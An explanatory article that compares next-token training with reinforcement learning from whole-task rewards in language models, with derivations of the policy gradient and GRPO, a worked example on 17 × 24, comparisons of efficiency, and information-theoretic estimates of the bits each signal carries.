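# Learning from Each Token and Learning from Whole-Task Outcomes in Language Model Training

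## How a language model learns from tokens and from outcomes

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. To write, it picks one of those pieces, appends it and runs the computation again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way. The model computes these probabilities with a neural network that has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the probabilities are useful.

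Every adjustment to a language model needs a signal that gives its direction. Training can raise the probability of each successive token in an existing text. It can also let the model attempt a whole task, give the finished attempt a single score, and make similar attempts more or less likely depending on the score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, contrasts per-token updates with tuning at the level of the whole response. Recent large models are trained both ways, and their developers have to decide how much computing power to use for each.

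### Tokens and probabilities

The pieces are tokens, which Lambert's *Lecture 1* describes as chunks of words. A model has a fixed list of them, its vocabulary. Beam, a model that the company Reflection released for anyone to download, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which a model continues the words "So long and thanks for". The model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with smaller probabilities for other words. If it picks "all", that word joins the context and the model computes new probabilities, with "the" now at 0.77. The probability of the continuation "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

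The same multiplication works for a text of any length. Write x for the prompt, y for the text that follows it, y_t for the token at position t, and y_{<t} for all the tokens of y before that position. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

These products shrink quickly as answers get longer. An answer of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 10⁻²³. In practice, people therefore use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Both training methods below use this sum.

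### Learning from each token

For next-token prediction the developer needs a text y that already exists, whether a web page or a solution that a person wrote out. Training then minimises this loss (a loss is a number that is large when the model does badly):

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1, that position adds nothing to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Only the probability of the actual next token enters the sum. Lecture slides from Vassar (2025) derive this from cross-entropy, a general measure of the gap between two distributions. The correct distribution puts 1 on the actual next word and 0 on all the others, so only the term for the actual word remains.

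The network gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Lowering the loss raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model had given it, and lowers each other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. The scores therefore change much more when the correct token was surprising than when the model had predicted it with near certainty.

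During this training, the model predicts each token from the true text before it, not from its own earlier predictions. At position 50 it sees the true first 49 tokens, even if it would have predicted half of them wrong. This is called teacher forcing, an idea that *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) credits to Williams and Zipser in 1989. It is also why the method takes so little compute. As *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) explains, the network takes in the entire true text at once, and a mask hides from each position everything that comes after it, so a single pass gives a prediction to correct at every position. When the finished model writes for a user, there is no true text to follow, so it has to continue from the tokens it has already produced.

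### Learning from a whole attempt

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from a prompt without an example answer. The model writes its own complete attempt y, called a rollout or episode, ending in a final answer. The attempt then receives a single numerical score, the reward R(y).

When a task has a checkable result, a program computes the reward by comparing the answer with the known one or running unit tests on the code, and returns 1 or 0. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). No such program exists for a poem or a piece of advice, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which of two answers they prefer, and their choices are used to train a separate reward model. The difference between that model's scores for two answers predicts how likely a person is to prefer one over the other. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference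 of 2 means about an 88% chance that the person will pick the higher-scoring answer.

The aim is to raise the average reward, but there is an obstacle. Next-token training works by calculus: it asks how the loss changes when a parameter changes slightly. A unit test that returns "pass" or "fail" has no slope to follow. The way round this, which Lambert derives step by step, is to leave the reward alone and differentiate the probability of each attempt. The average reward is the sum, over all possible attempts, of p(y | x) times R(y). Nudging the parameters changes only the p(y | x) part. Calculus also gives the identity grad p = p · grad log p, where "grad" means the direction in parameter space that increases a quantity fastest. Substituting it turns the sum back into an average over attempts, which the developer can estimate by sampling a few. The log of the product is a sum over tokens,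 as before, and the result is the basic policy gradient:

$$\text{grad } J = E\Big[\,R(y) \sum_{t} \text{grad} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here J is the average reward and E an average over attempts that the model itself samples.

The policy gradient formula closely resembles the next-token loss. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) presents the two formulas one after the other, and both contain the same sum over tokens. If every reward were 1 and a person had written the texts, the policy gradient would be next-token training. The two methods differ in who wrote the text and in the number that multiplies the sum, which is the same for every token in an attempt.

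Raw rewards work poorly as multipliers, though. If a reward model scores every answer between 7 and 9, the formula pushes up the probability of all of them, including the bad ones. So practitioners subtract a baseline from the reward and multiply by the difference, called the advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than expected. As long as the baseline does not depend on the attempt being scored, subtracting it makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update.

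Algorithms differ mainly in how they get the baseline. PPO (proximal policy optimization), which developers used for the first RLHF models, trains an additional network to predict the reward to come at each token. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics model, drops that network. It samples a group of attempts at the same prompt and compares them with each other:

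$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Here G is the number of attempts and "std" is the standard deviation of their rewards. Every token in attempt i gets the same advantage, A_i.

RL usually includes two safeguards. The first is needed because developers often update the model several times on one batch of attempts, and after the first update the model differs slightly from the one that produced the batch. Both PPO and GRPO therefore stop pushing a token's probability once it has moved far enough in the intended direction. The second safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the model as it was before RL. This penalty matters most in RLHF, where the reward model only approximates people's judgement. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have stopped using the penalty.

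### One multiplication, two updates

The example below uses the prompt "17 × 24", whose answer is 408. For simplicity, it treats each number and sign as one token. The probabilities are invented.

For the token-level update, the developer supplies a written solution: "17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408". The model predicts each token from the tokens before it in that solution. Suppose it gave the opening "17" a probability of 0.3, because the solution could just as well have begun with "Let's" or "First". It then gave "×" a probability of 0.95. At the end, after "340 + 68 =", it gave "408" a probability of 0.6 and the wrong answer "398" a probability of 0.2.

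The update pushes all of these tokens up, by 0.7 for the opening "17", 0.05 for the "×" and 0.4 for "408", and pushes "398" down by 0.2. The largest of the three upward pushes goes to the choice of how to begin, which has no bearing on whether the answer is right. The loss does not distinguish style from arithmetic. Still, the update includes the correct answer and a correct next step at every position.

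For the whole-task update, the developer supplies only the number 408 and a program that checks for it. The model makes four attempts and one succeeds, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Morris and colleagues used the same setup in one experiment, with four samples per problem and an exact-match reward, on 7,500 school-level word problems.

| Attempt | What the model wrote | Reward | Advantage |
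|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 17 × 25 = 425. 425 − 17 = 418 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 20 × 24 = 480. 3 × 24 = 62. 480 − 62 = 418 | 0 | −0.58 |

Every token of attempt 1 becomes more likely, and every token of the other three attempts becomes less likely. That includes "17 × 25 = 425" in attempt 3, even though it is correct and starts a neat shortcut. The only mistake in that attempt is in the final subtraction.

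Comparing attempts partly corrects this. Attempts 1 and 2 are identical up to the last token, so their advantages on the shared part add up to +1.15, and the good steps there are reinforced overall. At the last token, attempt 1 raises the probability of "408" and attempt 2 lowers that of "398", which also frees some probability for "408". The opening token "17" gets a net weight of only +0.58, because just one of the three attempts that begin with it succeeds. These figures leave out the original GRPO's division by the length of each attempt. This sorting of good steps from bad is crude with four attempts and improves only with many more.

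If all four attempts fail, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. It also learns nothing if all four succeed, because every advantage is again 0. *RePO* (2025) describes this as a weakness of GRPO on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. Training on the written solution would still have given the model a correction at every token.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all attempts have the same outcome. A lone success among eight attempts gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1.73 for a lone success among four and 1.0 for each success when half the group succeeds. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division to avoid this extra weighting. Lambert points out that some of the prompts affected are the hardest ones, where a rare success may be what the developer wants the model to learn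 from.

### The order of training stages in 2026

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Lambert gives a usual range of 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more; Beam was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion. Many developers now add a "mid-training" stage with more specialised material. Solar Open's mid-training used 1.15 trillion tokens, and the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) confirms that the objective was still next-token prediction.

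The result is a base model, which continues text but doesn't necessarily answer questions. Lambert prompted one, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later training stages, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

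Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) begins that change by applying the same next-token loss to chosen demonstrations of good answers. These demonstrations are no longer mostly short questions and replies. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports that "agentic" data, in which a model uses tools over many steps, grew from 5.7% to 68.9% of the target tokens during the small model's SFT.

RLHF and RLVR follow, usually in that order. Nanbeige4.2-3B went through SFT, two rounds of RLHF, RL on reasoning problems and finally RL on agentic tasks. But the order within RL isn't fixed. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's Muse Glimmer had one RL stage that used reward models, automatic checkers and task success together. SFT and RL can also alternate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, which made RL for reasoning famous, as a loop: SFT, RL, SFT on the RL model's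 best outputs, then RL again.

Pre-training is the only stage that always comes before RL. RL can only strengthen what the model already does some of the time, and all four attempts at 17 × 24 failed. Next-token training therefore has to raise the success rate above zero first. SFT helps with this, but a strong base model may not need it. DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the base model, without SFT.

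Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, says that post-training recipes changed more in the past year than in the three before it. In 2022, OpenAI's recipe for InstructGPT consisted of only SFT, a reward model and RL. In 2026, several developers train a set of specialists, each with its own SFT and RL, and then merge them into one model through on-policy distillation, in which the specialists score each token the final model writes. Reflection did this with Beam, after an RL run of more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. The specialists learn from whole-task outcomes during RL, and the final model learns from those outcomes indirectly, through the specialists' scores on each token.

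## What distinguishes the two signals, and what "efficient" means

Pre-training on web text and RL on coding tasks differ in three ways, so it is easy to attribute the effect of one difference to another. They differ in what is scored (each token or the whole attempt), who wrote the text the model learns from (people, another model or the model itself), and what the score measures (likeness to an existing text or success at a task).

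| Method | Grain of the score | Who wrote the text | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Token | Mostly people | Likeness to the text |
| SFT on demonstrations | Token | People or another model | Likeness to the demonstration |
| On-policy distillation | Token | The model itself | Likeness to a teacher's predictions |
| SFT on filtered successes | Attempt | The model itself | Success |
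| RLVR | Attempt | The model itself | Success |
| RLHF | Attempt | The model itself | Predicted human preference |

In SFT on filtered successes, also called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a developer samples many attempts from the model, keeps those that pass a check, and runs ordinary SFT on them.

*RL's Razor* (2025) shows why it helps to consider the columns separately. RL tends to erase less of a model's earlier knowledge than SFT does. The study separated two possible causes, training on the model's own fresh text and training on failed attempts (negative examples), by comparing four objectives on science questions that covered every combination of the two. Models trained on their own fresh text lost less earlier knowledge, whether or not the objective used negative examples.

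### The policy gradient as SFT on the model's own successes

Suppose a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Write P for the pass rate, the total probability of all the attempts that would succeed. Differentiating P, with the same rule for grad log p as before, gives

$$\text{grad } P = \sum_{y:\,R(y)=1} p(y \mid x)\;\text{grad} \log p(y \mid x)$$

Now multiply and divide by P. The fraction p(y | x)/P is the chance of drawing attempt y from the successful attempts alone, so the sum turns into an average over successes:

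$$\text{grad } P = P \cdot E\big[\,\text{grad} \log p(y \mid x)\;\big|\;R(y)=1\,\big]$$

The left side is the policy gradient, because with a 0/1 reward the average reward is the pass rate. The average on the right is the direction SFT moves the model when the training texts are successes the model has just produced. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves the same identity in a short lemma.

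Of the four attempts at 17 × 24, only attempt 1 succeeded. Without a baseline, the policy gradient averages four terms, three of which are zero, so it equals a quarter of the term for attempt 1. SFT on attempt 1 uses the whole term. The policy gradient is therefore the SFT gradient multiplied by the sample's pass rate, 1/4.

This explains why the table lists filtered SFT under "attempt", although it uses the next-token loss and adjusts every token. The classification depends on where the new information comes from, not on the loss formula, since *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) writes the SFT loss as one term for the whole reference answer. If a model trained on all its own attempts, good and bad, the updates would cancel out on average and it would learn nothing. Only the filter prevents this, and it accepts or rejects each attempt as a whole. A solution written by a person can provide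 new information at any token, because any token may be one the model did not expect.

### What the identity leaves open

The identity holds on average for one prompt, when the model generates the attempts. Real methods train on many prompts, using small samples of attempts that were often generated some training steps earlier.

When a model trains on many prompts, the factor P affects how much weight each prompt gets. Plain RL raises the average pass rate. Maximum likelihood, the principle behind next-token training, raises the average logarithm of the pass rate, which divides each prompt's gradient by its pass rate, P. A prompt that the model solves 1% of the time therefore gets 100 times as much weight as in plain RL. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives about 10 times the plain RL weight both to that prompt and to one with a 99% pass rate.

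Filtered SFT can have either weighting. If each prompt contributes the same number of successes, it has the maximum-likelihood weighting. If the developer pools every success, easy prompts dominate the training set and the weighting again includes the factor P. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) sampled 192 attempts at each of 100 counting problems from a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The 34 problems that were hard for the model supplied only 595 of the 7,961 successes in the training set.

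*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the weighting into a method, MaxRL. It averages over the successful attempts at a prompt instead of over all of them, so the developer divides by the number of successes. The justification is a series expansion:

$$\text{grad} \log P = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\text{grad pass@}k$$

Here pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Plain RL keeps only the first term. In its simplest form, MaxRL with N attempts per prompt keeps the first N terms, so more sampling brings it closer to maximum likelihood. For the prompt with a 1% pass rate, 16 attempts give a weight of about 15, and 128 attempts give a weight of about 72. In a maze task, MaxRL with 4 attempts per prompt beat RLOO even when RLOO used 128. RLOO is much like GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. MaxRL's inventors ran this test on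 a tiny model, but the gap is large for a one-line code change.

The identity also leaves out failures. In theory, pushing failures down moves the model the same way as pushing successes up, because the pushes over all attempts cancel on average. GRPO learns nothing from groups in which every attempt failed. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) extends the argument to these groups: penalising every attempt raises, on average, the chance that a later group contains a success.

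Individual pushes vary a lot around the average, though. At a pass rate of 1%, the average push from a failure is a ninety-ninth of the average push from a success. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that training on prompts where every attempt failed could do significant harm, and attributed most of GRPO's advantage over a plain policy gradient to skipping those prompts. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on successes alone, with fresh attempts at each round and GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability may move. It averaged 56.1% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.3% for GRPO. Training on successes alone improved the model faster at first, but its outputs soon became less varied and GRPO overtook it. In this setting, failures seem to have helped mainly by keeping the model's attempts diverse. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues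 (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, also report similar results for GRPO and repeated filtered SFT, though their version of filtered SFT trained on failures too.

Freshness also matters, because Russo shows that the identity is exact only for the first update after sampling. Later updates on the same successes pull the model towards a fixed target, the old model restricted to its successful answers, and are no longer policy gradient steps for the current model. On prompts with a reliable checker, this target succeeds every time, but a finite sample approximates it only roughly.

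Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, prove that reusing old samples can help. They study a model that chooses among a few fixed options and starts with a small probability of choosing the best. With three options and a starting probability of 1%, the model favors inferior options for roughly 10,000 steps if the samples are refreshed at every step. If they are refreshed about every 100 steps, it gets close to the best option in roughly 500 steps. Both figures leave out constant factors. The proof also assumes unlimited samples at each step, which language model training never has.

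In experiments on language models, training on fresh attempts has mostly worked better than reusing old ones. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) used SFT to shorten a model's reasoning. With attempts from the current model, answers became shorter and accuracy held. A version that generated new data only seven times, over the equivalent of 350 steps, shortened answers modestly and lost a lot of accuracy. In Chaudhry's study, filtered SFT on one set of attempts scored 10.9 points below GRPO on the 73 prompts that the model sometimes solved. Three rounds with new attempts recovered 3.2 points, although rerunning the same test on another machine could shift scores by 2.3.

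Chaudhry's gap probably doesn't contradict the near-tie that Xiong and colleagues found. Xiong and colleagues used about 860,000 problems and kept generating new samples, whereas Chaudhry's filtered SFT sampled once from at most 100 problems and trained on those samples several times, with easy problems dominating. The two methods perform similarly when the supervised one gets fresh samples and many problems.

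### Cases that test the definitions

**A task with a one-token answer.** When the answer is a single token, scoring each token and scoring the whole attempt are equally fine-grained, so granularity can't explain any gap between the two signals. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tests a close equivalent, an image classifier that makes one decision per picture and is trained on either the correct label or a 0/1 reward for its guess. Training on labels improved the classifier steadily, but the plain policy gradient made no meaningful progress, even with a very large number of guesses per image. The policy gradient equals the label gradient multiplied by the probability of a correct guess, which is about 1 in 1,000 for an untrained classifier with 1,000 classes. MaxRL, using the same guesses and rewards, came close to training on labels once it had enough guesses, so much of the gap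 came from how the policy gradient weights the label gradient.

**DPO.** Direct preference optimization trains on pairs of answers, a preferred y⁺ and a rejected y⁻, with the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p(y^{+}\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p(y^{-}\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)$$

Here p_ref is usually the model before this training, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. DPO uses the same criterion as RLHF and scores whole answers, but in its original form it learns from a fixed collection of text, as SFT does. Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) note in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* that each logarithm splits into a sum over tokens, so DPO can be read as a source of token-level rewards. The preference still covers the whole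 answer, so the model has to infer how to divide it among its tokens. DPO's behaviour resembles that of supervised learning. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that DPO's updates kept pointing towards where training eventually ended up, while PPO's updates were mostly at right angles to that direction.

The original GRPO divides an attempt's advantage by the number of tokens in the attempt and applies the result to every token. This isn't a token-level signal, because good and bad tokens in the same attempt get the same value. Dividing by length also means that each token is penalized less in a longer failed attempt. With an advantage of −0.58, the penalty per token is 0.0058 if the attempt has 100 tokens and 0.00058 if it has 1,000. Samineni and colleagues argue that this encourages long answers, and that developers have mistaken some of the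 extra length for better reasoning.

GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, removes another token-level part of GRPO, the limit on how far each token's probability may move. Because the reward is for the whole answer, GSPO compares the new and old models' probabilities for the whole answer, adjusted for length, and keeps or drops the answer as a unit. GRPO and GSPO both have a whole-task signal by the definitions used here.

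In **reinforcement pre-training**, which Dong and colleagues proposed in 2025, the model reads the start of an ordinary text, writes out some reasoning and then guesses the next token. It makes several attempts at the same position and earns a reward when the guess matches the text. As in RLVR, the model writes its own reasoning and gets one score per attempt. An RL method can therefore reward matching a text, as pre-training does, whether or not the text is useful to a reader.

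### Five measures of efficiency

Efficiency is a gain divided by a cost, and "RL is inefficient" leaves the cost unstated. The gain might be the rise in accuracy on unseen tasks. For the cost, a developer can count any of the following:

- tokens processed, meaning everything the model reads or writes during training, including failed attempts
- compute, in arithmetic operations or chip-hours
- distinct tasks, however many attempts the model makes at each
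- update steps, the number of times training adjusts the parameters
- hours of human labour spent on demonstrations, answers, tests or preference judgements

The same number of tokens can take different amounts of compute. By a common rule of thumb, running a model over a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and learning from it takes another 4. Training on a token of existing text therefore takes about 6 operations per parameter, while a token of a rollout takes about 8 because the model has to generate it first. The model also generates one token at a time, which leaves chips idle more often than processing a whole text in one pass.

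Chaudhry reports most of these costs for the full set of 100 prompts, on which the untrained model scored 67.3%.

| | Filtered SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy (points) | 2.3 | 11.5 |
| Distinct prompts | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts sampled | 19,200 | 19,200 |
| Tokens trained on | 15.9 million | 23.0 million |
| Update steps | 1,992 | 300 |

On this evidence, RL is more efficient than filtered SFT by every measure in the table. It gained 5 times as much per prompt, about 3.5 times as much per training token and 33 times as much per update step. The last ratio overstates its advantage, because a GRPO step used 64 attempts and a filtered SFT step about 16.

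GRPO, however, trained on 230,000 tokens per prompt. Training four times on 100 written solutions of 500 tokens each would take 200,000 tokens in total, less than GRPO used on one prompt, so a gain of 0.1 points would match GRPO's gain per token. Chaudhry did not test this, but if the solutions helped at all, they would probably produce a larger gain per token. RL can therefore get a lot out of 100 prompts and still use tokens very inefficiently.

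Ranking methods by update steps can also give the opposite result from ranking them by attempts. Strict on-policy training uses each batch of attempts for one step and then discards it. Chen and colleagues kept training on a single batch, from about 1,000 prompts, and found that the model needed dozens of steps to get the full benefit, whereas developers usually stop at around four. Using fresh attempts for every step makes each step more useful but leaves much of each batch unused. If the model takes many more steps on the same batch, it eventually drifts far from the one that wrote the attempts, and training becomes unstable.

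A method can also improve quickly per training step but learn less overall from a fixed set of tasks. When *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trained a small model repeatedly on the same school-level mathematics problems, GRPO peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL improved more slowly but overtook GRPO at about 30 passes and reached a higher peak.

Efficiency also depends on which gain is measured. GRPO raised the accuracy of Chaudhry's model on a single sampled attempt from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%, depending on the prompts. With 64 attempts per problem, the model already solved 98% of a set of 100 problems before GRPO, and the trained models solved slightly fewer. The training is therefore a large gain for a user who sees one answer, but not for a developer who can check 64 answers automatically.

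The amount of human labour needed depends mostly on where the tasks come from. If an expert needs 20 minutes to write out a solution and 1 minute to supply the final answer, 100 hours of work produces 300 demonstrations for SFT or 6,000 answers for RL. Chaudhry's problems came with answers from a program, so further tasks needed almost no labour. Pre-training needs less labour than RL because the web's text has already been written, and the developer only has to collect and clean it. For most of what users ask, RL would still need someone to build the task and the checker.

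## How much information each signal carries

One pass/fail score after a 10,000-token rollout seems to give a model much less to learn from than a correction at each of 10,000 tokens of text. Information theory provides a way to measure the difference. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information when it happens, a quantity called surprisal. Heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit, an event with a 1 in 8 chance carries 3 bits, and a certain event carries none. The next-token loss at one position is the surprisal of the actual token, calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2, so a loss of 0.69 is about 1 bit.

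### Ord's estimate

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates how many bits a model can gain from the computation needed to produce one token and learn from it. His estimate appears in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's website.

For pre-training, Ord starts from the vocabulary size, about 50,000 tokens for GPT-3 and 100,000 for GPT-4. Identifying one token from a vocabulary that large, with no other information, takes about 16 bits. The next token carries about 11 bits for a model that predicts from token frequencies alone, and about 3 bits for a model well into pre-training, which can also use the preceding text. Ord uses 3 bits as the figure for most of pre-training.

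A pass/fail reward carries at most 1 bit, however long the rollout was. Major labs don't usually publish the length of their rollouts, so Ord estimates it from public figures. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and its May 2025 update used about 23,000, so he takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable minimum for training on long reasoning. For agentic work, he uses figures from METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including input, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that about 1 million of those tokens were output.

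| Rollout length (tokens) | Most bits per token from a pass/fail reward | Gap with 3 bits per token | Gap with 16 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 16,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 160,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 3 million | 16 million |

With rollouts of 10,000 to 1,000,000 tokens, the gap is therefore a factor of 30,000 to 3 million for most of pre-training. Ord states a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, which is lower than his own inputs imply, by a factor of 30 at the bottom of the range and 3 at the top. A gap of only 1,000 would require rollouts of about 330 tokens, though Ord notes that developers train on shorter rollouts before the long ones. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* also gives roughly 1,000, as an order of magnitude for rollouts of thousands of tokens. Including the compute used to generate each rollout (8 operations per parameter instead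 of 6) would widen the gap from 30,000 to 40,000.

Ord checks the 3 bits against the size of GPT-4, which he puts at about 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens. At roughly 30 bits of storage per parameter, the model has room for about 3 bits per training token. The match surprised him, but it is probably a coincidence, because a parameter stored in 32 bits doesn't hold 32 bits of knowledge. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn, so any improvement in prediction had to come from memorisation. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

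At 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-4 could store about 0.36 bits per training token. That is 3,600 times the most RL could deliver per token with rollouts of 10,000 tokens, and 360,000 times with rollouts of a million tokens. Both ratios are within the range Ord stated. The true capacity may be higher. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier studies trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little. In their tests, the width a one-layer model needed to memorise a set of facts grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But the result is hard to apply to GPT-4, because their largest set had only 49,920 facts and their measure of model size excludes the table of token vectors, which grew with the dataset.

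Ord's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact capacity. GPT-4 would have to hold less than 1 bit per 100,000 parameters for it to have learned less per token from pre-training than the maximum possible from million-token rollouts.

A constant gap in information, however large, shifts the curve of performance against compute without flattening it, so it doesn't by itself mean that RL scales badly. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that RL training needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute when the model answers. A constant gap can't explain this, but rollouts that get longer as training goes on would flatten the curve.

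### Bits per sample at different pass rates

One bit per rollout assumes that the model succeeds about half the time, as Ord says in a footnote. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, worked out in 2025 what happens at other pass rates. He splits the quantity in two:

$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{compute}} = \frac{\text{samples}}{\text{compute}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}}$$

Long rollouts reduce the number of samples per unit of compute. Patel's addition is that RL usually gets fewer bits from each sample as well. To isolate this, he considers an answer that is one token long. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which is also its pass rate. If training supplies the correct answer as a label, the model gains −log₂ p bits. A pass/fail result comes out as "pass" with probability p, and its average surprisal is the binary entropy:

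$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Pass rate p | Label, −log₂ p (bits) | Pass/fail result, H(p) (bits) | Label ÷ pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.00018 | 92,000 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.081 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens starts in the top row. Nearly every attempt fails, so each failure carries almost no information.

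The effects of rollout length and a low pass rate multiply. At a pass rate of 1%, the outcome of a 10,000-token rollout carries 0.081 bits on average, compared with 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%. The same length of text, at 3 bits per token, carries 30,000 bits. The ratio of text to outcome information therefore rises from 30,000 to about 370,000.

Patel plots the pass rate p on a logarithmic axis because he considers a linear one very misleading. The label carries more information when p is below 0.5 and the pass/fail result carries more when p is above it, so on a linear axis each seems to have the advantage over half the range. Patel takes scaling laws, the regularities that relate a model's loss to its training compute, to imply that each tenfold rise in p takes about the same amount of compute. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 would then take as much compute as going from 1 in 1,000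 to 1 in 100. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal compute, and the stretch from 0.5 to 1 takes up only 6% of an axis that begins at 1 in 100,000. A model that learned the task entirely by RL would spend most of its training at pass rates where a pass/fail result carries almost no information.

This reading of the scaling laws is debatable. The laws describe loss, not pass rates, and the error rate may be a more natural measure for a model that already does well. If raising the pass rate from 90% to 99% takes as much compute as raising it from 0% to 90%, the right-hand end of the axis should be stretched too. Developers also start RL after pre-training, usually on tasks the model already solves some of the time, so they skip much of the left-hand end.

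Raising the pass rate gives RL more information per result only up to 50%, after which H(p) falls again. At a pass rate of 99%, a result carries 0.081 bits, the same as at 1%, and at 99.9% it carries 0.011. Ord points out that this could be a problem when developers want to make a model reliable at something it can already do.

### Why a pass/fail result never carries more than the label

The result of an attempt can't contain any information about the correct answer that the label lacks, because anyone who has the attempt and the correct answer can work out whether the attempt passed. The bottom row of the table, where RL appears to get three times as much information as a label provides, therefore can't be right.

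Pass/fail feedback appears to carry more information than the label because an average is being compared with a single case. The 0.47 bits is an average over passes and failures, whereas the label carries 0.15 bits only when the correct answer is the one the model favoured. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives one a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The label then carries 0.15 bits nine times in ten and 3.32 bits one time in ten, which averages 0.47 bits. This matches the pass/fail average because ruling out one of two answers establishes the other. If the model instead spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over ten answers, the label averages 0.80 bits, while a test of the favoured answer still averages 0.47.

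The label also carries more information in individual cases. Suppose the correct answer had probability 0.9, but the model tried a wrong answer whose probability was 0.02. The label carries 0.15 bits, while the failure carries 0.03 bits because it rules out only a 2% possibility.

Patel's conclusion about low pass rates mostly holds after this correction, provided that the model spreads its probability over many wrong answers. Suppose the model instead assigns probability 0.01 to the correct answer and 0.99 to a single wrong answer. One failure then rules out the wrong answer and carries 6.64 bits, as much as the label. Usually, however, the 0.99 is spread over thousands of wrong answers, and each failure rules out just one of them.

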